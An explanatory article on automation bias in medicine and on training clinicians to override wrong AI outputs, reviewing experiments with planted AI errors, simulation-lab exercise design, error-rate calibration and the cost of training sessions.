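# Training physicians to override medical AI: simulation practice, accuracy disclosure and seeded test cases

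## What appropriate reliance on medical AI means and why it is hard

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate patients' risk of dangerous conditions, and suggest diagnoses. In most of these uses, the software advises a clinician, who makes the decision. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026, *Clinician in the loop*). This review protects patients only if clinicians can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Experiments show that they often cannot, and researchers have looked for ways to help them do this better.

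A disagreement at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, illustrates the decision whether to follow or override medical software. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts it from the perspective of Adam Hart, a nurse there for 14 years. An ambulance had brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's protocol then required intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse told Hart to start them. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that, because her kidneys were failing, the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

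Hart believes that this averted a life-threatening complication. He may well be right, but nobody can be sure because the woman never received the fluids. Scientific American does not report whether she had sepsis. If she did, the software correctly flagged the infection, but the protocol behind the alert called for the wrong treatment. Clinicians who go against an AI system often have to decide before they know whether they are right, and sometimes they never find out.

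### Override, over-reliance and under-reliance

An override is a clinician's decision to act against an AI system's output. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

| | AI output is right | AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **Clinician overrides it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

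The table is a simplification because it leaves out what the clinician would have done alone. Strictly, over-reliance means following advice that is worse than the clinician's own unaided decision, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is better than what the clinician decides instead. If a radiologist accepts an AI report that misses a small fracture, but would have missed it without the AI too, the AI did not cause the mistake. To distinguish such cases from over-reliance, experimenters need to know how the same clinicians perform without AI, and some of the best-known experiments did not measure this.

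Physicians can make mistakes both by accepting a system's wrong outputs and by overriding its correct ones. Suppose a system is right in 90% of cases. A physician who corrects half of its errors but also overrides 6% of its correct outputs gets 89.6% of cases right, slightly fewer than if they had accepted every output. Training that teaches physicians only to be suspicious could therefore easily do harm.

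Accepting and overriding an AI tool's advice also have different consequences for the clinician. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to unnecessary care. A doctor who overrides it has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and faces liability for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. A cautious doctor might therefore accept the flag despite thinking it is wrong.

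### Automation bias and automation complacency

Automation bias and automation complacency are easy to confuse. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Automation complacency is the decline in checking that sets in when a system is nearly always right. A radiologist who notices a shadow but dismisses it because the AI marked nothing shows automation bias. If she no longer searches that corner of the image because the AI has been right for months, she shows complacency, and she never finds any contrary evidence to weigh.

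The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency, treats both as risks of a change in the clinician's job. Clinicians used to produce a diagnosis or a letter from scratch. Increasingly, they review an AI system's output and accept, reject or revise it, often with little insight into how the system reached its conclusion. According to AHRQ, clinicians become more complacent as the system becomes more reliable, while time pressure and heavy workload contribute to automation bias. The agency notes the irony that hospitals often buy AI tools to reduce workload, and clinicians may achieve that reduction by reviewing less carefully.

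Eye tracking can show how readers check images when they use AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study in which Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers interpret mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Their eyes also settled on the images slightly less often (0.44 times a second, down from 0.47) and for slightly less time. Chen's team calls this consistent with automation bias, though less looking is closer to complacency as defined above. Gaze changed much less than detection did, so less looking is probably not the whole explanation.

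The readers could dismiss the tool's false alarms, even though its missing marks misled them. On healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, the share they correctly cleared (their specificity) rose from 21% to 39%. The study is small, with ten readers and 60 selected cases, but it has an unaided baseline, which other studies lack.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, contrasts automation bias with algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from an algorithm.

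### What happens when the advice is wrong

Trust is a clinician's attitude toward a system, while reliance is what the clinician does with its output. An early experiment gives good reason to doubt that hospitals can use a questionnaire about trust to measure reliance.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who see many chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant reviewed eight X-rays online, each with a short patient history and diagnostic advice. The advice was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Participants then rated the advice and made a diagnosis.

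Radiologists rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI rather than a colleague, but they followed it about as much, and the label made no significant difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues could not explain why. The difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or radiologists may have given the answers they thought they should give.

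The accuracy of the advice did matter. Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Each participant saw only two pieces of inaccurate advice. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians got the diagnosis wrong both times, while 28% and 17% respectively resisted the advice both times. None of the measured characteristics, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would be misled. The percentages who erred or resisted both times are only a rough measure of susceptibility to bad advice, because two cases are few. Some of the errors would surely have happened without the advice, but nobody read the X-rays unaided, so the study could not measure how many.

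In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how far experience protects radiologists from automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes below come from a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

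| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study became well known for the results in the right-hand column. Even the very experienced group, with more than 15 years of practice on average, missed over half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The middle column shows that when the suggestion was correct, every group still overrode it by choosing the wrong category in nearly a fifth of cases. Some of this is probably ordinary disagreement over neighbouring categories, but the same radiologists still followed bad suggestions and rejected good ones in a single sitting.

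These percentages do not apply directly to working clinics. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) stresses that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a deployed product. The error rate of 12 in 40 is also high. AHRQ cites a review of more than 500 radiology studies that found a median diagnostic accuracy of 89.4% for deep learning, the technique behind most current image-reading AI, though many of those studies were of doubtful quality. Rarer errors do less total harm, but they may be harder to catch if complacency works as AHRQ describes.

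Other studies find that expertise gives more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the rate at which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the rate for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an experiment on skin disease in which incorrect AI assistance did not mislead primary care clinicians. In the same experiment, wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation cut laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. These studies differ in task, kind of error and number of readers, and it would be inaccurate to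 call physicians either helpless against wrong advice or immune to it.

Students are at the other end of the scale of expertise. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations to three groups. Each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. One group of 37 saw no explanations, the second saw correct AI-generated explanations, and the third saw misleading ones, which often argued from accurate premises to a false conclusion. Solan (2026) reports in *Study* that students answered 21% of questions correctly without explanations, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones.

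The explanations' influence is clearer in the wrong answers than in the accuracy scores. In the misleading group, 70% of errors were the wrong option that the explanation promoted, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. These errors made up roughly 64% and 20% of all answers, respectively. Confidence also rose, from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale, whether or not the explanation was correct. Students who had read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

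Teng and colleagues conclude that for novices the harm from false explanations outweighs the benefit from correct ones. The evidence for the direction of the harm is convincing, but the lack of benefit from correct explanations is harder to interpret. If the questions had five options, as licensing questions commonly do, 21% is about what guessing would produce. Students given a correct explanation still got 77% of the questions wrong, which is hard to reconcile with how readily the others accepted false ones. The trial provides little evidence about qualified physicians.

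A newer experiment with an unaided baseline shows both failures in the same people. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students, classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI assisting them had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

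When the AI was right 90% of the time, participants working with it scored about 81%, so their overrides lowered accuracy. When it was wrong every time, they scored 58%, far better than the AI but worse than they had done before seeing its output. Half of the participants had to commit to their own classification first, a technique called cognitive forcing, but this did not improve performance overall. Only 12.5% reported noticing the AI's decline unprompted, and 37.5% did when asked. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 as the AI's accuracy dropped from 90% to zero. Participants' confidence in their own unaided judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although that judgement was no less accurate than before.

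### Vigilance as a safeguard

Before the most recent of these trials, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argued in a JAMA commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, that human vigilance is a weak foundation for the safe use of AI because people are prone to err and their vigilance is unreliable. They suggested design strategies to make it more effective.

Later writers put more weight on the conditions under which clinicians work. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, a legal analysis, Price (2026) argues that physicians and other providers are poorly prepared for the burden of oversight. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, whose commentary is summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, name four things a clinician needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene.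 Hart knew that fluids were dangerous, but the authority came from a physician who happened to be within earshot.

Vigilance still has value. Participants in the heart-sound experiment rejected many wrong outputs, and more than a quarter of Gaube's radiologists resisted all the bad advice they received. The dispute is over whether to strengthen the clinician's check or depend on it less. Price wants both, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). In the short term, he would give clinicians clear, limited roles, with onboarding, training and monitoring. In the long term, he would have regulators evaluate some AI systems as tools that can work without constant oversight.

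### Three ways to strengthen the check

General teaching about AI may not be enough. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy programme still reasoned worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors. The methods below are more specific, and each targets a different weakness.

Simulation practice is meant to teach clinicians to recognise a bad output and act against it, using staged cases in which the AI is sometimes wrong. Accuracy disclosure means telling clinicians how often a system is right, overall or for a given kind of case, and is meant to correct their expectations. A hospital can also use the accuracy figures to judge whether clinicians disagree with the system about as often as they should. Seeded cases contain a known error and are mixed into real work, sometimes as part of an organised exercise called a reliance drill. They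 are meant to keep clinicians attentive when genuine errors are rare.

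## How an exercise in overriding AI is built in a simulation lab

Airlines faced a similar problem decades before hospitals did. Automation made flying safer and more consistent, but pilots who relied on it lost some of their skill at flying by hand and noticed less about the state of the aircraft, which made them even more dependent on it. One senior pilot called the younger ones "children of the magenta line" because they could follow the coloured course line on their displays but lacked the skill and confidence to fly without it.

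In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, ophthalmology researchers and three members of Lufthansa's flight safety department draw lessons for medicine from this history (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the problem persists even in an industry with a mature safety system. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on the auto-throttle to hold their speed while approaching San Francisco, without realising they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air, and the crash killed passengers and injured many more.

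Pilots now keep up their manual skills in simulators and on routine flights when the weather is good or the workload low. The European Union requires 48 hours of simulator time every three years. Simulators let pilots rehearse failures that are too rare or dangerous to practise in the air.

Ong and colleagues make five recommendations for medicine. Hospitals should measure how well clinicians perform without AI and consider requiring a minimum amount of unaided practice. Medical schools should teach independent reasoning before they introduce AI tools. The profession should agree on the minimum clinicians need to know about AI, and clinicians should understand in practical terms what a tool bases its output on. Finally, clinicians should train in simulated scenarios in which the AI fails, to learn when to trust, question or override it. The article only proposes this training, but the press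 release calls for it to be mandatory, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Using medical AI as 'autopilot' risks deskilling of clinicians* (2026).

Ong and colleagues also suggest unannounced "surprise breaks", in which a hospital withdraws the AI to see whether staff can work safely without it. These breaks are closer to what the magenta-line pilots needed, but they give physicians no practice in judging wrong outputs.

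The article is an opinion piece with no data of its own, and it acknowledges that aviation is an imperfect model because patients vary more than aircraft and healthcare lacks aviation's well-funded central safety bodies. The most important difference for training is how the systems fail. An automatic landing system has published limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and standard alerts for when it reaches them, whereas a language model can produce a confident wrong answer without warning. Much of a pilot's training can therefore start from an alarm, while a physician has to learn to notice errors without one. The success of flight simulators is only weak evidence that anyone can teach this skill.

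Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers based a similar proposal on research into how organisations treat their staff. In a 2025 JAMA Health Forum article, they argue that hospitals expect physicians to use AI to reduce errors, but leave them to work out when to defer to it and to take the blame if they misjudge. In *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*, published in Medical Economics, Myers compares this to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying it.

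The three authors, quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, recommend simulation as "a low-stakes environment for experimentation" where physicians could become familiar with a system without putting patients at risk. In Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, Patil says that simulation could be part of continuing education as well as medical school, and that hospitals should track which AI advice turned out to be useful. Because the instructor knows which outputs are wrong, trainees can also find out straight away whether they were right, which Hart in Nevada never learned.

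### The Imperial College study

Researchers at Imperial College London have built most of an exercise in overriding AI, though as an experiment. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) observed 38 intensive-care physicians, about half of them with more than five years' experience, in a simulated ward. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, one after another. The room held a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a researcher played the nurse.

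After assessing the patient, the physician chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They also rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A screen then showed the AI system's doses with four kinds of explanation, and the physician answered the same questions again. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. This question distinguishes mild disagreement from a belief that the patient is in danger.

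The AI system was fictional, and the researchers wrote its recommendations. They told participants that it had done well on past data but that nobody had tested it prospectively. Four of the six recommendations were safe. The two unsafe ones were for far too much or far too little of a drug, such as a steep rise in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure. The first recommendation was always safe, so that participants began with some trust in the system.

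Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe recommendations because it also counts cases in which the physician asked for senior help. This is reasonable, since a senior colleague would probably have stopped the dose, but the 29% for safe recommendations leaves out requests for help. The abstract's comparison of 92% with 29% therefore makes physicians look better at telling unsafe recommendations from safe ones than they were.

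Junior physicians stopped unsafe recommendations about as often as senior ones but asked for a second opinion far more often (70% versus 28%). In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Only two of the 38 physicians accepted an unsafe dose, and both were junior.

The physicians also wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, report that these physicians' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. Physicians paid little extra attention to the explanations, though the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. How useful they said an explanation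 was did not correlate with how much they looked at it. Festor and colleagues add that physicians did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after an unsafe recommendation.

The most likely reason is that the doses were so extreme that intensive-care physicians could reject them immediately. This would also help explain why these physicians did much better than the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, who mostly accepted wrong suggestions. The Imperial team acknowledges that its definition of "unsafe" may have inflated the rate at which physicians stopped the AI. Explanations may matter more when an error is subtle and the reader can check the explanation against the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports such a benefit for chest X-rays.

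The Imperial study measured participants' behaviour without training them to recognise unsafe advice, and the researchers did not retest them to see whether the experience had changed them. The 83% is therefore a baseline for one group of specialists facing obvious errors without time pressure.

### Building a session

To turn an experiment like this into training, instructors need to add feedback and choose cases for what physicians can learn from them. They first choose what kind of error to plant.

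| Planted error | Example | What the trainee practises |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A handover summary leaves out a patient's rising need for vasopressors | Searching the original records for what is missing |
| False alarm | A tool warns of a drug interaction that poses no danger to this patient | Dismissing an alert and giving a reason |
| Unsafe dose | A tool recommends stopping a vasopressor while the patient is in shock | Checking a number against the patient's condition |
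| Plausible but wrong reasoning | A chatbot lists accurate findings, then names a diagnosis that they do not support | Checking each step from the findings to the conclusion |

Exercises should spend more time on omissions than they usually do, because nothing on the screen looks wrong when the AI leaves something out. Teng, Tsuei and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating adaptive expertise in critical care*, consider silent failures potentially the most dangerous kind in intensive care. They propose an "AI sign-out drill", in which a team reviews an AI-generated patient summary. The team traces each key claim to the source data, identifies what is missing, states what remains uncertain and decides what would make them stop and escalate. Pharmacists and prescribers would need other material, such as the simulated medication cases in *When AI Gets it Wrong* (2026), which include missed drug interactions,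 false warnings and wrong doses. Missed interactions were the most common error in those cases, but the researchers designed the AI outputs, so the count doesn't measure how often real systems make each mistake.

Instructors also have to decide how large the errors should be. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study outside medicine, experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the rating was two points out and 55% when it was four points out. They also caught fewer false negatives (40%) than false positives (51%). If physicians behave similarly, a session made up of extreme overdoses will produce high scores and teach little, so it would make sense to begin with large errors and move on to smaller ones. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also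 defer to an AI output more when they find it harder to verify, so later cases should require the trainee to look something up or examine the patient again.

#### Judgement before advice

The trainee should record a judgement before the AI output appears. Columbia DBMI describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation first. A review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends an independent first assessment for the same reason. It also recommends practising with intentionally wrong AI advice and pausing whenever the advice conflicts with the patient's condition.

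The heart-sound experiment showed that an early judgement does not guarantee a better final decision. A record of that judgement still lets the instructor tell whether the AI misled the trainee or the trainee would have made the same mistake alone. The first problem calls for practice in holding to a sound judgement, and the second for ordinary clinical instruction.

#### Time pressure and the decision

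The Imperial physicians could take as long as they liked, but staff on a busy ward cannot. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the research, lists time pressure among the factors that can make clinicians more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A time limit trains physicians to decide which outputs to check when they cannot check them all. But if the instructor imposes it from the start, a trainee who misses an error may not know whether they lacked the skill or the time. Running the first cases without a limit avoids this.

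The trainee then decides what to do about the patient, because spotting an unsafe dose protects no one if the physician lets it run. The options should include accepting the output, changing it, stopping it and calling a senior colleague. Asking for help was a large part of how the junior physicians at Imperial stayed safe, and an exercise that allows only "accept" or "reject" would teach trainees not to ask. A colleague who argues for the AI, as the scripted nurse did, lets the trainee practise holding a position under social pressure. The colleague should sometimes be right, so that the exercise isn't biased against the AI.

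#### Feedback and debrief

After each case or at the end of the exercise, the instructor reveals which outputs were wrong and shows the trainee's first judgement, the AI output and the final decision side by side. Trainees then explain in a debrief why they accepted or rejected each output. *Artificial intelligence to support debriefing in simulation-based healthcare education* calls debriefing a central component of simulation-based teaching. The debrief has to cover good advice that trainees rejected as well as bad advice they accepted, because discussing only the planted errors would give them the impression that overriding is always the skilled choice.

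Some cases have no single right answer. The Imperial physicians' doses varied widely before they saw any advice, even though they had the same information about each patient. Festor's team asked specialists who were not taking part to check that the cases and recommendations were credible. Instructors would need a similar panel and should tell trainees when its members disagreed.

### How many of the outputs should be wrong?

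A third of the recommendations at Imperial were unsafe because an experiment needs enough errors to measure. A training session also needs enough errors for trainees to practise on. But if half of the outputs are wrong in the lab and only 5% are wrong on the ward, a trainee who goes by experience will leave the lab expecting the system to be wrong half the time.

This could do harm. Suppose a physician's own judgement conflicts with the AI in 80% of the cases where the AI is wrong and in 20% of the cases where it is right.

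| | Conflicts where the AI is wrong | Conflicts where the AI is right | Chance that the AI is wrong, given a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lab cases, 50 with errors | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 100 ward cases, 5 with errors | 4 | 19 | 17% |

In the lab, a trainee who overrides the AI at every conflict will be right four times out of five. On the ward, a physician with the same skill who did this would override 19 right outputs to catch 4 wrong ones. That is sometimes worth doing, because a 17% chance of a fatal dose justifies a pause, especially if the pause takes only one phone call. But the physician needs to know that the chance of an AI error in a conflict is 17% on the ward, not 80% as in the lab.

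The rates from Imperial support the same conclusion. If physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones on a ward where 5% of recommendations were unsafe, they would stop about 4 unsafe and 28 safe recommendations in every 100. Many of the 28 stops might do no harm, since the physician's own dose could be just as good, but they would remove much of the reason for having the system.

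It is uncertain whether trainees would come to expect errors as often as they occur in the lab. Participants in the heart-sound experiment barely lowered their trust as the AI got worse. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who had to judge an AI system's accuracy overestimated it by about 30%. People who are this slow to notice errors may not leave the lab with an exaggerated expectation of them, but then they would also learn little from the session about how reliable the system is.

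Using the ward's real error rate does not solve the problem. At an error rate of 5%, a session of six cases would contain no errors about 74% of the time. Getting two errors would take 40 cases on average, or more than three and a half hours at the 5.4 minutes per case that Nagendran and colleagues recorded.

The simplest remedy is to tell trainees that the session contains far more errors than they will see on the ward, and to give them the real error rate if the hospital knows it. Instructors could also split the practice into a short session in the simulation lab, to teach trainees what errors look like, and a longer series of quick computer cases with few errors, to let them practise staying alert when nearly everything is right. Some of the correct outputs should be surprising, because if every surprising output is wrong, trainees will learn to reject them all. Festor and colleagues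 note that a system designed to improve on current care will sometimes recommend something unusual that is better than what the physician had in mind.

The most promising remedy is to plant errors where the real system makes them. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, tells Knowable Magazine that radiologists need to know more than a tool's overall accuracy. If a tool is 95% accurate, for example, they also need to know that it will be wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved in the scanner. Trainees who see most of the errors on scans blurred by movement can learn to be careful with such scans, and this lesson still applies on the ward, even though errors are much rarer there. But the hospital has to know where its system fails, and it may have to write new cases whenever the vendor updates the software.

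### Current training and the cost of a session

Few physicians have had much training in AI. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of the 1,419 who answered the question about training, 27% had received none from any source. Only 11% of those with some training described it as "a lot", which is about 8% of everyone who answered. Most (92%) wanted more training. Asked how they would like to receive it, 39% chose a live "sandbox" for experimenting with tools, and 49% chose to have it included in their training on electronic health records.

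In the survey, 28% of physicians used AI to summarise patients' charts, while only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. A drill on omissions in a summary would therefore be relevant to more physicians' daily work than a drill on a wrong diagnosis.

Some existing teaching is much cheaper than simulation. A one-hour University of Chicago (2026) session covers failures such as fabrication and flattery, and safeguards against them. A lecture can teach many people at once, but it doesn't let them practice stopping a dose.

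The Imperial study gives an idea of how much staff time that practice takes. Each physician spent about an hour on the experiment, while one researcher played the nurse and another recorded the answers. That is at least two staff hours per physician, not counting time to write and pilot the cases or to debrief. At this rate, a hospital with 500 physicians would need 500 hours of their time and 1,000 hours of staff time to give each physician one session. For comparison, the European requirement for pilots averages 16 hours a year.

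Training in groups would cost less. In *AI meets simulation*, students learning to use an AI tool for skin conditions took turns, with one group treating the mannequin while another observed with a checklist. Observers use no extra room time and can join the debrief, but they do not make the decision themselves. Cases on a computer would be cheaper still and could practically include many correct AI outputs for each wrong one. However, they leave out the nurse, the mannequin and most of the pressure of a ward.

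## Whether training makes physicians better at catching AI errors

There is some evidence that simulation practice helps people catch errors, but it comes from engineering students running a simulated spacecraft cabin. Studies of physicians mostly show problems that training has not prevented.

People who call for "AI training" may mean teaching, warnings or exposure. Teaching covers how AI systems work and why they fail. A warning tells clinicians that a system makes mistakes and that they should check it. In exposure, clinicians work with a system that makes mistakes, catching some and missing others. Simulation practice is exposure, usually with some teaching and a warning beforehand.

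### Teaching about AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, which is more AI training than most physicians have had.

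Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half of the physicians were offered error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

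| | Error-free advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors, so they understate how much the errors lowered accuracy in the other three. If the physicians given flawed advice did as well as the others on the cases without errors, they chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. Some of them probably never read the flawed advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

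The trial can't show whether the course worked, because every physician had taken it and there was no untrained group for comparison. It compared good and bad advice, and it shows that physicians with 20 hours of teaching are still vulnerable to bad advice. Untrained physicians might have done much worse with the same flawed recommendations, or they might have done better, if the course made its graduates more willing to use ChatGPT.

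The trial also had no group working without AI. Part of the 14-point gap may therefore come from one group missing good advice that raised the other group's scores. The trial does not separate this effect from physicians abandoning a correct diagnosis because ChatGPT suggested a wrong one.

Teaching may still be useful for other reasons. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians may gain more from language models when they also receive AI-literacy training. But that overall benefit could come entirely from accepting more of the AI's correct advice, while physicians catch the same share of its errors or even a smaller one.

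Qazi's group later tested whether a different remedy, prompts at the moment of decision, could reduce the bias (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

### Warnings and reminders

A warning takes almost no effort to give, so it would be useful if it worked. In a 2008 experiment at the Berlin Institute of Technology, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared a warning alone with a warning plus exposure to the aid's errors.

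In one study, 24 engineering students supervised a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, which controlled cabin oxygen, pressure and temperature. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested how to fix it. The students could check the aid by clicking on gauges and graphs, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds. They also had two side tasks that competed for their attention.

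During training, the experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then handled all ten training faults correctly. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenters told the students after each practice unit how well they had detected faults.

The test lasted 100 minutes. The aid worked properly for the first nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked this fault until the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. Each group had only about a dozen students, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

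Every student had heard the warning, so the experiment does not show whether it helped, but most still relied on the alarm. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, only 22% of the warned-only group overlooked it, about the same as in the other group. Experiencing one real failure had apparently made the warned-only group rely less on the alarm, but in a hospital that first failure would involve a patient.

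#### A question with every case

A reminder at each decision might work better than a single warning at the start. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested a similar approach with 20 physicians in Japan. They read 20 histories based on real patients, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI system, and had three minutes per case to give up to three diagnoses of their own. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the lists contained the correct diagnosis.

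Ten of the physicians also had to say, for every case, whether they believed the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list. The researchers called this step trust calibration because it was meant to match a physician's trust to the system's real reliability. It didn't improve their diagnoses. Physicians who were asked the question were right in 41.5% of cases, and those who were not asked were right in 46%, a difference that could easily be chance.

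When answering the question, the physicians correctly accepted 87 of 100 lists that contained the diagnosis, but recognised only 36 of 100 that did not. The question made them consider whether the AI was wrong but gave them no new way to find out. Nobody told them how accurate the system was or whether their previous answer had been right.

Answering the question may even have encouraged physicians to trust the AI. Afterwards, the group that had answered it estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, while the other group estimated 45%, which was close to the true figure. With ten physicians in each group, this difference was not statistically significant.

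Physicians also made the right diagnosis in 54.5% of cases when they judged the list correctly, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. The researchers take this as a sign that better calibration could improve diagnosis. The more obvious explanation is that a physician who already knows the diagnosis can easily see whether it is on the list. If so, the way to improve calibration would be to teach more medicine.

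### Practice with a system that fails

The Berlin students who had experienced missed alarms became better at noticing them, but not at anything else that Bahner and colleagues measured. At the end of the test, the aid raised an alarm but named the wrong fault, and 74% of the students followed it. The share was almost the same in both groups, although by then the aid had missed at least two faults for every student.

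Their checking shows why. Students who had experienced missed alarms looked at the gauges more often while the aid was silent (about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 in the other group). Once the aid had named a fault, both groups checked only about 60% of the readings relevant to its diagnosis. The students who had experienced missed alarms had learned that the aid could stay silent during a fault, but they still trusted its diagnoses.

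Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that produced the opposite pattern. Participants who had encountered false diagnoses in training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no diagnosis.

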